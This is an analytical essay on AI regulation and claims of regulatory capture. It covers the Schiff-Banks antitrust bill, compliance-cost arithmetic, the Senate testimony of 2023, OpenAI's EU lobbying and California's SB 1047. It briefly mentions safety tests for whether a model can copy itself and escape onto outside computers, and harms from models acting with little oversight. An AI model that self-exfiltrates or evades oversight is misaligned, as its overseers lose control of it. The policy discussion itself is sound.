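Before Amodei wrote his essay, Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 23 July, alongside a House version. The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct. Companies could share information about serious AI security risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI to reduce those risks.

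For the second kind, the companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, describing the risk and the restriction, but they wouldn't need its approval. The public would not see the notices. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct served another purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall. Google supports the bill, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026).

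*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill. It was still unclear in early December whether the exemption would become law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported then that negotiators had agreed to include the three export-control bills, but Congress had not yet released the final text.

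Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting, and the department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes Jonathan Kanter, who formerly held that post, as saying that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption. These reassurances fit the sharing of technical warnings much better than a joint slowdown. The antitrust agencies issued a similar statement about cybersecurity in 2014, but it covered technical information about threats, not the timing of product releases.

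A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which explains how the department views a specific plan. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that these reviews often take months and that federal guidance doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state claims. Its authors advised the bill's sponsors, so they have a stake in the argument, but the September lawsuit illustrates the point about private plaintiffs. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which presents the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but several still wanted guidance or a business review letter.

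If Congress passed the Schiff-Banks bill, labs that wanted to slow down together could sign a contract with much less fear of a lawsuit, but a lab that preferred to race could choose not to sign.

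## How could a safety rule help the companies that ask for it?

A law that binds every frontier developer can cost some of them more than others. A company that pays less than its rivals can end up better off despite its own costs. Critics such as David Sacks think this explains why some AI companies ask for regulation. They call it *regulatory capture*, where a regulator, or the rules it applies, comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The accusation mixes up three different ideas from economics.

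### Truckers, coal mines and bootleggers

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule takes $1 a year from each of 200 million consumers and gives the money to ten firms. Each firm gets $20 million a year, enough to justify a lot of lobbying, and hardly any consumer will notice. Stigler thought an industry would want control over the entry of rivals, as well as subsidies and fixed prices. He tested his theory partly on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States where farmers owned many trucks, and so had a reason to resist the railways, tended to allow heavier trucks. In AI, the equivalent of control over entry would be a licence that officials grant quickly to existing developers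 and slowly to new ones.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a dominant firm can gain from an increase in its own costs when its rivals' costs rise more. The rivals raise their prices or sell less, which lets the dominant firm charge more. It gains if the price it can get for its current output rises by more than its average cost. For example, if a rule adds $1 per unit to its costs and $3 to its rivals' costs, and the market price rises by $2, the firm earns an extra $1 per unit. The coal dispute behind the *Pennington* case shows how this might work. A small mine operator alleged that the union and the large operators had agreed to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per ton, so they could bear those wages more easily.

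Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win political support. Baptists support closing liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers support the same law because they sell more when the shops are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. In the AI debate, researchers who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and a company that expects to gain customers would be the bootlegger, although one company can easily be both.

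One of these accounts can be true without the others. A law might raise rivals' costs even if nobody had captured the agency and it applied the law honestly, exactly as Congress intended. A bootlegger's support also doesn't make the Baptists wrong, since closing the shops might still reduce drunkenness.

### A compliance bill for companies of different sizes

In an example with made-up numbers, a law covers every frontier developer with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and complying costs each of them $50 million a year for testing, audits, security and lawyers.

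| Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 million | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | $50 million | 1% |
| $600 million | $50 million | 8.3% |
| $500 million | $50 million | 10% |
| $499 million | 0 | 0% |

The smallest covered company bears the heaviest burden. A company just under the threshold pays nothing but would owe $50 million if it grew by $1 million. This gives it a good reason to stay small or sell itself to a larger company.

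For the largest company the cost is a rounding error. (Anthropic is in this class: Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites a report that its revenue was running at $65 billion a year.) Whether such a company gains depends on how many customers it wins from weaker rivals:

gain = profit margin × extra revenue − compliance cost

If complying with a safety rule costs $50 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue and a 50 percent margin on new sales needs $100 million of extra revenue to break even, an increase of 0.2 percent. With the same margin, a company with $600 million in revenue would need to grow by 17 percent. It may also lose customers to smaller companies that are exempt from the rule and pay nothing to comply. Such a rule could therefore help the largest and smallest companies at the expense of those in between.

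Real laws can soften this effect or make it worse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft of June 2026 allowed penalties of up to $1 million per day. Thirty days at that rate would cost the $600 million company 5 percent of its annual revenue and the $50 billion company 0.06 percent. Anthropic wants penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would be fairer to the smaller company.

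The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, sets requirements in tiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to provide transparency and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Only developers in the top tier, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would have to retain an outside organisation for continuing assessment. Tiers make the added requirements at each threshold smaller. But if a company at the bottom of the middle tier had to pay the $50 million from the example, that would equal all of its revenue, or about 15 percent of its yearly AI spending. Young AI companies are funded mostly by investors, so the share of spending is probably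 the better measure of what they can afford.

### The accusation from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said they were stoking fear of human extinction, which lobbyists then used to argue for harmful laws. The same week Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting regulatory capture of the AI industry. Both men had an interest in the debate, since Ng invests in start-ups and Meta was publishing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can run and alter.

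Trump administration officials later made the same accusation. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

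In August 2026 Sacks criticised a proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. He said that Amodei and Hassabis were both behind it and that it would really be a government agency approving models before release. In a recording that the partisan site Freedom Bunker transcribed, he called it "a DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences and is notorious for its queues. He predicted that models would wait in line, that China would win and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

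The complaint that approvals would be slow is separate from the complaint about capture. A slow agency would also delay OpenAI and Anthropic, which expect a lot of revenue from each release. The delay would help them only if it hurt newcomers more, for example because a start-up ran out of money while waiting or officials dealt with familiar applicants first.

Amodei's essay of 30 November drew more criticism. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that rules suited to labs with large legal teams would let incumbents write them and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for, and wrote that "the regulatory capture could not be more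 obvious". He was referring to Anthropic's October draft bill, particularly its compute threshold.

### Do thresholds protect start-ups?

The companies reply that the rules they support don't apply to start-ups. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors. He pointed out that California's SB 53 has a $500 million threshold, and that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's lower threshold. OpenAI gave the same reply in September, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

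The companies can also argue that anyone able to train a frontier model can afford to comply. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on research would pay another 5 percent under the illustrative law. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that it is hard to imagine a start-up meeting a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED answered that a few promising start-ups arguably could, because competitive models now take billions of dollars to develop.

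The reply works well against the crudest form of the accusation. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that builds on somebody else's model would have no duties under most of these rules. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in start-ups, claims in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills burden even small developers. That may be true of other AI bills, but the frontier laws impose their heaviest duties only on large developers. But Amodei overstated when he wrote that SB 53 completely exempts companies below its $500 million revenue threshold. Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has to publish some information and report serious incidents, and those above the revenue threshold have additional duties.

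Thresholds can also change. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic proposed covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if the company also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to Hot Air, Sacks objects that the draft bill sets the same compute threshold, which is 1 percent of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train today's frontier models, and that California and New York both chose 10^26. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters would cross Anthropic's compute threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. In October Sacks warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

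He is right that 10^25 is a poor description of the frontier. But if the bill keeps the framework's $500 million threshold, as Anthropic's description suggests, it would cover few companies at first. The framework adjusts that threshold for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so more companies will eventually cross it if AI revenue keeps growing.

Anthropic has raised its suggested revenue threshold and lowered its compute threshold. In 2025, its *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending as an example. The revenue figure it suggests is now $500 million. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 later in 2025, it called 10^26 FLOP an acceptable starting point, but it now suggests 10^25.

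There is a reasonable safety case for lowering the threshold. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less compute to train as methods improve, and it wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. OpenAI would base duties on what a model can do, not on the size of the company. Both positions make sense if the aim is to prevent disasters, but they also weaken the promise to exempt start-ups. If a small company can build a dangerous model cheaply, Congress must either cover that company or leave the danger unregulated.

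Exempt companies might have to comply anyway because their customers insist. Many corporate buyers already require software start-ups to complete SOC 2, a security audit that US law doesn't generally require. Similarly, a bank that buys AI from a covered developer might ask every other supplier for the same paperwork. This is speculation for now, and it seems more likely for security standards than for biological-weapons tests, which matter little to a bank buying a customer-service chatbot.

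The cost of complying with a rule can also depend on how a company releases its models, not just on its size. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could in extreme cases require a developer to restrict access to a model it has already released. A company that runs its models on its own servers can do that quickly, but one that has published its weights can't, because other people have copies. The power may well be justified, but it would raise some rivals' costs even without a size threshold. Amodei says that good rules would leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks.

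### Who writes the tests and who does the checking

Companies could also gain an advantage by shaping the details of a law. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary measures will show lawmakers how pacing could work in practice. If Congress then required those measures of everyone, Anthropic would already have paid for most of them, while its rivals would have to start from nothing. However, a company that had simply tried a sensible precaution first would gain the same advantage.

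The assessors are more controversial. In his September post, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that METR is independent "when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", as quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Hot Air goes further, claiming that Anthropic's associates would end up auditing everybody. It bases this on funding, friendships and a shared background in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good using evidence and calculation. These ties are a reason to require disclosure, but they don't show that an evaluator would take orders from Anthropic.

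In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi raises the opposite worry, that an evaluator picked by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that evaluators would come from a Commerce Department registry and that labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This arrangement would encourage labs to look for a lenient evaluator, a problem Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying team, said the company was still considering how to prevent it.

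If each lab picks its own evaluator, evaluators friendly to Anthropic can't do xAI much harm unless the registry lists few others. It might list few at first, because Anthropic itself says that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. To keep labs from shopping for lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggests, among other remedies, assigning highly rated ones at random. That would stop xAI from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it could also give xAI one with ties to Anthropic. The framework also suggests making evaluators disclose their funding and shareholdings, paying them from an industry-wide fund, and possibly having a government agency eventually do the evaluations itself, which would all help with both problems.

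### Research on capture in AI policy

Most of the argument so far is about what could happen. The most direct research on how AI companies influence policy in practice is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024), which uses interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy to examine which outcomes would count as capture and how companies try to bring them about. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence what policymakers talk about, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and information management in 9.

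The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Sacks and Ng describe nearly the reverse. The study is limited because it collected opinions and didn't trace any particular rule to a company's influence, and because the interviews took place before the companies made their strongest requests.

The comments that people and companies send to agencies about proposed rules are a more measurable record. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at how these comments bring evidence to regulators. In an earlier study outside AI, Yackee and Yackee (2006) found that US agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and did so much less for other commenters.

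AI policy may be especially vulnerable to industry influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the fact that companies know far more than officials do. Officials therefore ask for help from experts, many of whom work for the companies. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) similarly doubts that the government understands these models any better than their developers do. If it doesn't, an agency with the power to block a model would depend on the developers for advice on when to do so.

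*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It also expects pressure from other groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, and these groups might capture an AI regulator at the developers' expense.

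Sacks says Anthropic's draft bill would cover too many companies. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argues that the bill sets too high a bar for blocking a model, requiring more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The article also reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Sacks and Mother Jones could both be right, because a law can be expensive for a mid-sized company to obey and still almost never stop a dangerous model.

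## What did developers ask for in 2023, and did they keep asking?

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate subcommittee asked Sam Altman how Congress should regulate AI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, also testified. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

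### Altman's licensing agency

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. He also wanted models to pass safety tests before deployment, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Third, he wanted independent experts to audit whether models met the standards, so that the government wouldn't have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

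Senator Jon Ossoff asked which systems the law should cover. Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He said regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other companies in the lead. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects, though he admitted that a smaller model could still cause great harm.

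Altman also exempted his company's current products. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology, he answered that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. GPT-4, the company's best model at the time, would not have needed a licence, and the proposal would have restricted OpenAI very little until a later model crossed a threshold that nobody had yet set.

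Altman's written request was weaker than his spoken one. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above the threshold. To register a model, a company would only have to tell the government about it. Senators remembered the licensing proposal, but Congress could have required only registration and still claimed to have followed his advice.

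Senator Josh Hawley then asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. But he rejected a "calendar-clock pause" because nobody had said what would happen when the six months ended. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training. That is stricter than testing before release, and he didn't explain how anyone would test a model before it was trained.

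### Where IBM and Marcus disagreed

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under this approach, which IBM calls precision regulation, a company using AI to screen job applicants would have to assess its effects and check for bias, while a tool with little effect on anyone's life would face few duties. She told Senator Lindsey Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary, because existing regulators could act in their own fields. When asked about licences, she said only "some of them, potentially, yes". She later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that Congress might also need a specialised agency.

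IBM had no chatbot competing with ChatGPT and mostly sells technology to other businesses, so rules on uses would have put many of the duties on its customers. OpenAI's proposal would have put them on the company that trained the model. But Hirono pointed out a practical weakness in Montgomery's approach. People can use the same general model to write a joke or to mislead voters, and its developer can't know in advance which they will do.

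Marcus agreed with Altman about licensing but wanted it sooner. He proposed a review modelled on the Food and Drug Administration's, in which a company would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its risks before offering it to about 100 million people. An agency would keep monitoring the product after release and could recall it. Because the requirement depended on the number of users, it could have applied to a chatbot that Altman considered too weak to need a licence, but would not have applied to a more dangerous model that a company used only internally.

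Marcus also warned about regulatory capture, five months before Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made the accusation. He feared that only big companies would be able to follow burdensome rules, a danger Altman had just named. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried more about resources. He told the witnesses that companies would "run circles" around a new agency if it lacked enough money and scientific expertise. He had also heard plenty of industries tell Congress that "we're all in favor of rules, but not those rules", although he thought these witnesses were sincere.

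### The other proposals of 2023

OpenAI made its most radical proposal six days after the hearing, in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The post suggested that the leading developers might agree, with the backing of a new organisation, to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, or that governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of. It also called for an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that could inspect systems above a threshold, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies would start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

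In February, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had suggested a limit on the growth of computing power instead. The two limits could have quite different effects. If growth is steady, the time needed to reach a given increase is

years = log(total increase) ÷ log(growth factor per year)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that labs would otherwise quadruple their computing power each year, and that better methods triple what they get out of it each year. Their effective computing power would then grow 12-fold a year, and a 1,000-fold increase would take about 2.8 years. If the labs agree to no more than double their computing power each year, the effective total grows 6-fold a year, and the same increase takes about 3.9 years. Even a limit that seems this severe delays the result by only about 13 months, because the methods keep improving.

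A limit on capability would also cover gains from better methods, but enforcing it would require a way to measure capability. OpenAI didn't propose a measure or a rate. It said that models below the threshold should be exempt from "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits", and that the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published its own blueprint, *Governing AI*, on 25 May. It called for a new agency to license the most capable models. Developers would have to notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks and test their models extensively before release. Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that ran these models. Licensing data centres could have given the government a practical way to enforce the rules, since frontier models need a lot of hardware to run. It could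 also have favoured companies that already owned large, secure data centres, including Microsoft.

Dario Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had just promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. Amodei said legislation could go further and require every new powerful model to pass such tests before release. He also wanted tests at checkpoints during training, tighter security for chips and models, and money for research on measuring AI's dangers. He acknowledged in his written testimony that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. Altman had listed slower American progress among the risks of a badly designed agency.

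In comments to the Commerce Department in June, Google argued against a new "Department of AI" and for a "hub-and-spoke" system, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would advise the regulators that already oversee banks, hospitals and other industries. A banking regulator knows more about lending than a new AI agency would, but no existing regulator was responsible for deciding whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a biological weapon, the kind of danger Altman and Amodei wanted to test for.

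The leading developers disagreed from the start, and Congress could have chosen from several designs. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a bipartisan framework for an independent licensing body and named GPT-4 as an example of a model it should cover. This went further than Altman's proposal, which would have left out current models. Congress never passed the framework.

### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

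Meanwhile, the European Union was drafting the AI Act, which would apply to products already on sale. In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had worked to weaken the law while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. TIME had obtained documents through freedom of information requests, including a white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022. The company wanted to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the "high-risk" category, which carried legal duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

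The white paper dealt with several provisions of the draft:

- **The misuse clause.** Under draft Article 4c, a provider of a general-purpose system could avoid the high-risk duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions. It would lose this exemption if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI asked officials to delete that condition. Instead, providers would have to assess possible misuse periodically and take reasonable measures against it.
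- **Generated content.** An amendment in the European Parliament would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text that people could mistake for human writing, or realistic fake audio and video of real people. OpenAI warned that this might cover both GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E. It preferred to rely on Article 52, which required companies to disclose that content was artificial.
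- **Changes to a system.** A provider of a high-risk system would have needed a new conformity assessment, meaning a check that the system met the law's requirements, after every substantial modification. OpenAI wanted an exception for safety improvements that it didn't expect to harm anyone. If harm appeared later, the company would have to reverse the change and get a new assessment before reintroducing it.

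OpenAI's objection to the misuse clause was reasonable. A company that looked hard for possible misuse would find some and lose its exemption, so the clause gave companies a reason not to look. The argument about modifications was reasonable too, because a slow assessment could delay an urgent fix. But the first two changes would have kept OpenAI's main products out of the strictest category, and the duties it offered in return were lighter than those it wanted to avoid.

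OpenAI answered that EU policymakers had asked for its views, according to extracts from the TIME article in BHRRC's *OpenAI allegedly lobbied EU*. Its spokesperson told TIME that the draft law had changed substantially since then and that the company still supported the EU's goal of safe AI. But IBTimes reports that a European Commission source said OpenAI worried about overregulation and "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

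OpenAI wrote the white paper two months before it launched ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing, which helps its case a little, but it still held the position at the time of the hearing. In London that month, Altman criticised the draft's high-risk category and said OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the law. Two days later, he said the company had no plans to leave.

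The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* notes that the text included some of OpenAI's proposed amendments. That doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change, because Microsoft, Google and the US government had lobbied in the same direction. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), American officials warned that the risk-management duties would be very burdensome for providers of general-purpose systems and sometimes impossible to meet.

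Altman's statements were technically consistent. He told the Senate that current models didn't need licences, and he told Europeans that current models weren't high-risk. A company could say both because it sincerely believed them, or because it preferred regulation of products it didn't sell yet.

### The retreat in 2025

By March 2025, OpenAI's proposals no longer included the licensing agency. Lehane (2025) set out what OpenAI wanted from the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration was preparing. The Commerce Department would offer companies a single "front door" to the federal government, where they could share information about risks, have their models tested and receive classified intelligence about threats. Participation would be "purely voluntary".

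In return, the companies would get protection from state laws. Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year and argued that differing state laws would slow innovation. He asked for federal law to pre-empt state rules on the security of frontier models, which he noted would take an act of Congress. He gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such rules, although the governor had vetoed it six months earlier.

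The licensing rules proposed in 2023 would have exempted companies that were small or behind the frontier. Under the 2025 plan, a frontier developer could instead avoid state rules by joining a voluntary federal programme. In the two-lab game, E would be zero under this programme because it had no penalty for racing. Pre-emption would also remove any penalty that the states had imposed.

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after his first appearance, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval like the EU's. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light-touch federal framework and found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of state rules.

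| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Government approval** | A licence for the most capable models, which an agency could revoke | Heavy-handed prior approval would be "disastrous" |
| **Safety testing** | Tests that a model must pass, plus independent audits | Voluntary testing with federal agencies |
| **China** | A reason to design the rules carefully | A reason to protect companies from state rules |

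Cruz's question was leading, since hardly anyone favours heavy-handed regulation. Altman could oppose a European-style system and support licences for a few extremely capable models without contradicting himself. But in 2023 he told Graham that an agency should be able to take a company's licence away, and two years later neither he nor Lehane was asking for such an agency.

Anthropic also asked for less in 2025 than it had in 2023. In his first testimony, Amodei called for tests that every powerful model would have to pass. In June 2025 he asked only for a national transparency standard, though he wanted it to be binding and opposed the proposed freeze on state laws. OpenAI had moved further, from proposing a licence to proposing a voluntary programme.

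### Why did OpenAI change its position?

The new administration is the most obvious explanation. Lehane's submission opened with a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders and soon cited Vice President Vance, who was already suspicious of AI companies that asked for regulation. Asking this White House for a licensing agency would have been futile. Anthropic also asked for less, which supports this explanation because both companies faced the same government.

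The change of government may explain why OpenAI stopped asking for federal licences, but the company was already resisting more immediate binding rules before then. It opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, and was trying to narrow the EU's rules two years before that.

Competition from China had become more visible. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025, and Lehane wrote that it showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He also argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. But the same would be true of a federal licence, and it was already true in 2023. Altman warned the Senate that year that a badly designed agency might let China make faster progress, but he thought the United States could lead on both AI and regulation, partly because of its power over the supply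 of chips. A narrower lead is a good reason to want faster approvals, but a weaker reason to make participation voluntary.

At the 2025 hearing, Altman told Senator Brian Schatz that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works. He may well have meant it, but what he had learned was about governments and didn't make the models any safer. Lehane likewise argued for pre-emption on the basis of competition and the burden of state laws, and gave no new evidence that frontier models were less dangerous than OpenAI had thought.

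OpenAI believed that the systems Altman had wanted to license were getting closer. Lehane described the American industry as approaching AGI. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would soon manage tasks that take a person days or weeks. Altman had asked for licensing in 2023 because he thought AGI would be powerful enough to need it. On that reasoning, his request should have become more urgent by 2025.

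Commercial interest explains more of the record than the other three explanations do, because OpenAI lost interest in licences as AGI got closer. A company protecting its products would have done the same as licences became more expensive for it, whereas a company sincerely worried about future systems would have pressed harder for them. In 2022 and 2023, both companies would have behaved in much the same way, accepting strict rules for distant models and resisting them for GPT-3.

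No internal document confirms that OpenAI acted out of commercial interest, and the administration changed at the same time, so the two causes are hard to separate. Altman also told Kennedy in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, so personal greed doesn't work as a simple explanation. Most likely, commercial interest determined which rules OpenAI resisted throughout, and the new administration made it easy for the company to stop supporting the one strict rule it had backed. Neither cause had a permanent effect, since OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules again in September 2026, when Trump was still in office and Chinese companies were still competing.

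## Who backed California's SB 1047, and who fought it?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required companies that train very large AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought it, Anthropic cautiously approved of it after winning changes, and Elon Musk supported it. Both chambers passed it in late August by at least three to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

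### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of computing power costing more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP costing more than $10 million. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) described the targeted models as so advanced that "they are not yet known to exist".

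SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety and security protocol describing the developer's tests and safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the developer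 would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. These penalties applied only if the violation caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer might also have to pay damages. But the attorney general could seek a court order to stop a violation before it caused any harm.

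### Could it have slowed a developer down?

Most of these duties would have cost developers money without delaying a model. A company could fail its audit and still release a model, because the bill didn't make release depend on the auditor's verdict. Developers also had to have a working way to shut a model down, but the bill let them specify when they would use it.

The bill's strongest provision would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it for anything except training and evaluating it. On a natural reading, this would also have kept them from using such a model to help build the next one.

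However, the developer would have judged the risk first and wouldn't have needed anyone's permission to proceed, so the Assembly committee was right that this wasn't a licensing regime. The developer would have had up to 30 days after first using or releasing the model to send the attorney general a signed statement about the risks. The attorney general could have demanded the full safety plan earlier, but a lawsuit would probably have come after the model was in use.

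SB 1047's penalties were larger than those in SB 53, California's 2025 law, but still modest. For a model whose computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. In the two-lab game, where one unit is $1 billion, E would therefore be at most 0.1 for a first violation and 0.3 for a later one. E would have to exceed 2 for each lab to prefer slowing down whatever its rival did. Damages could have added much more, but only after a disaster.

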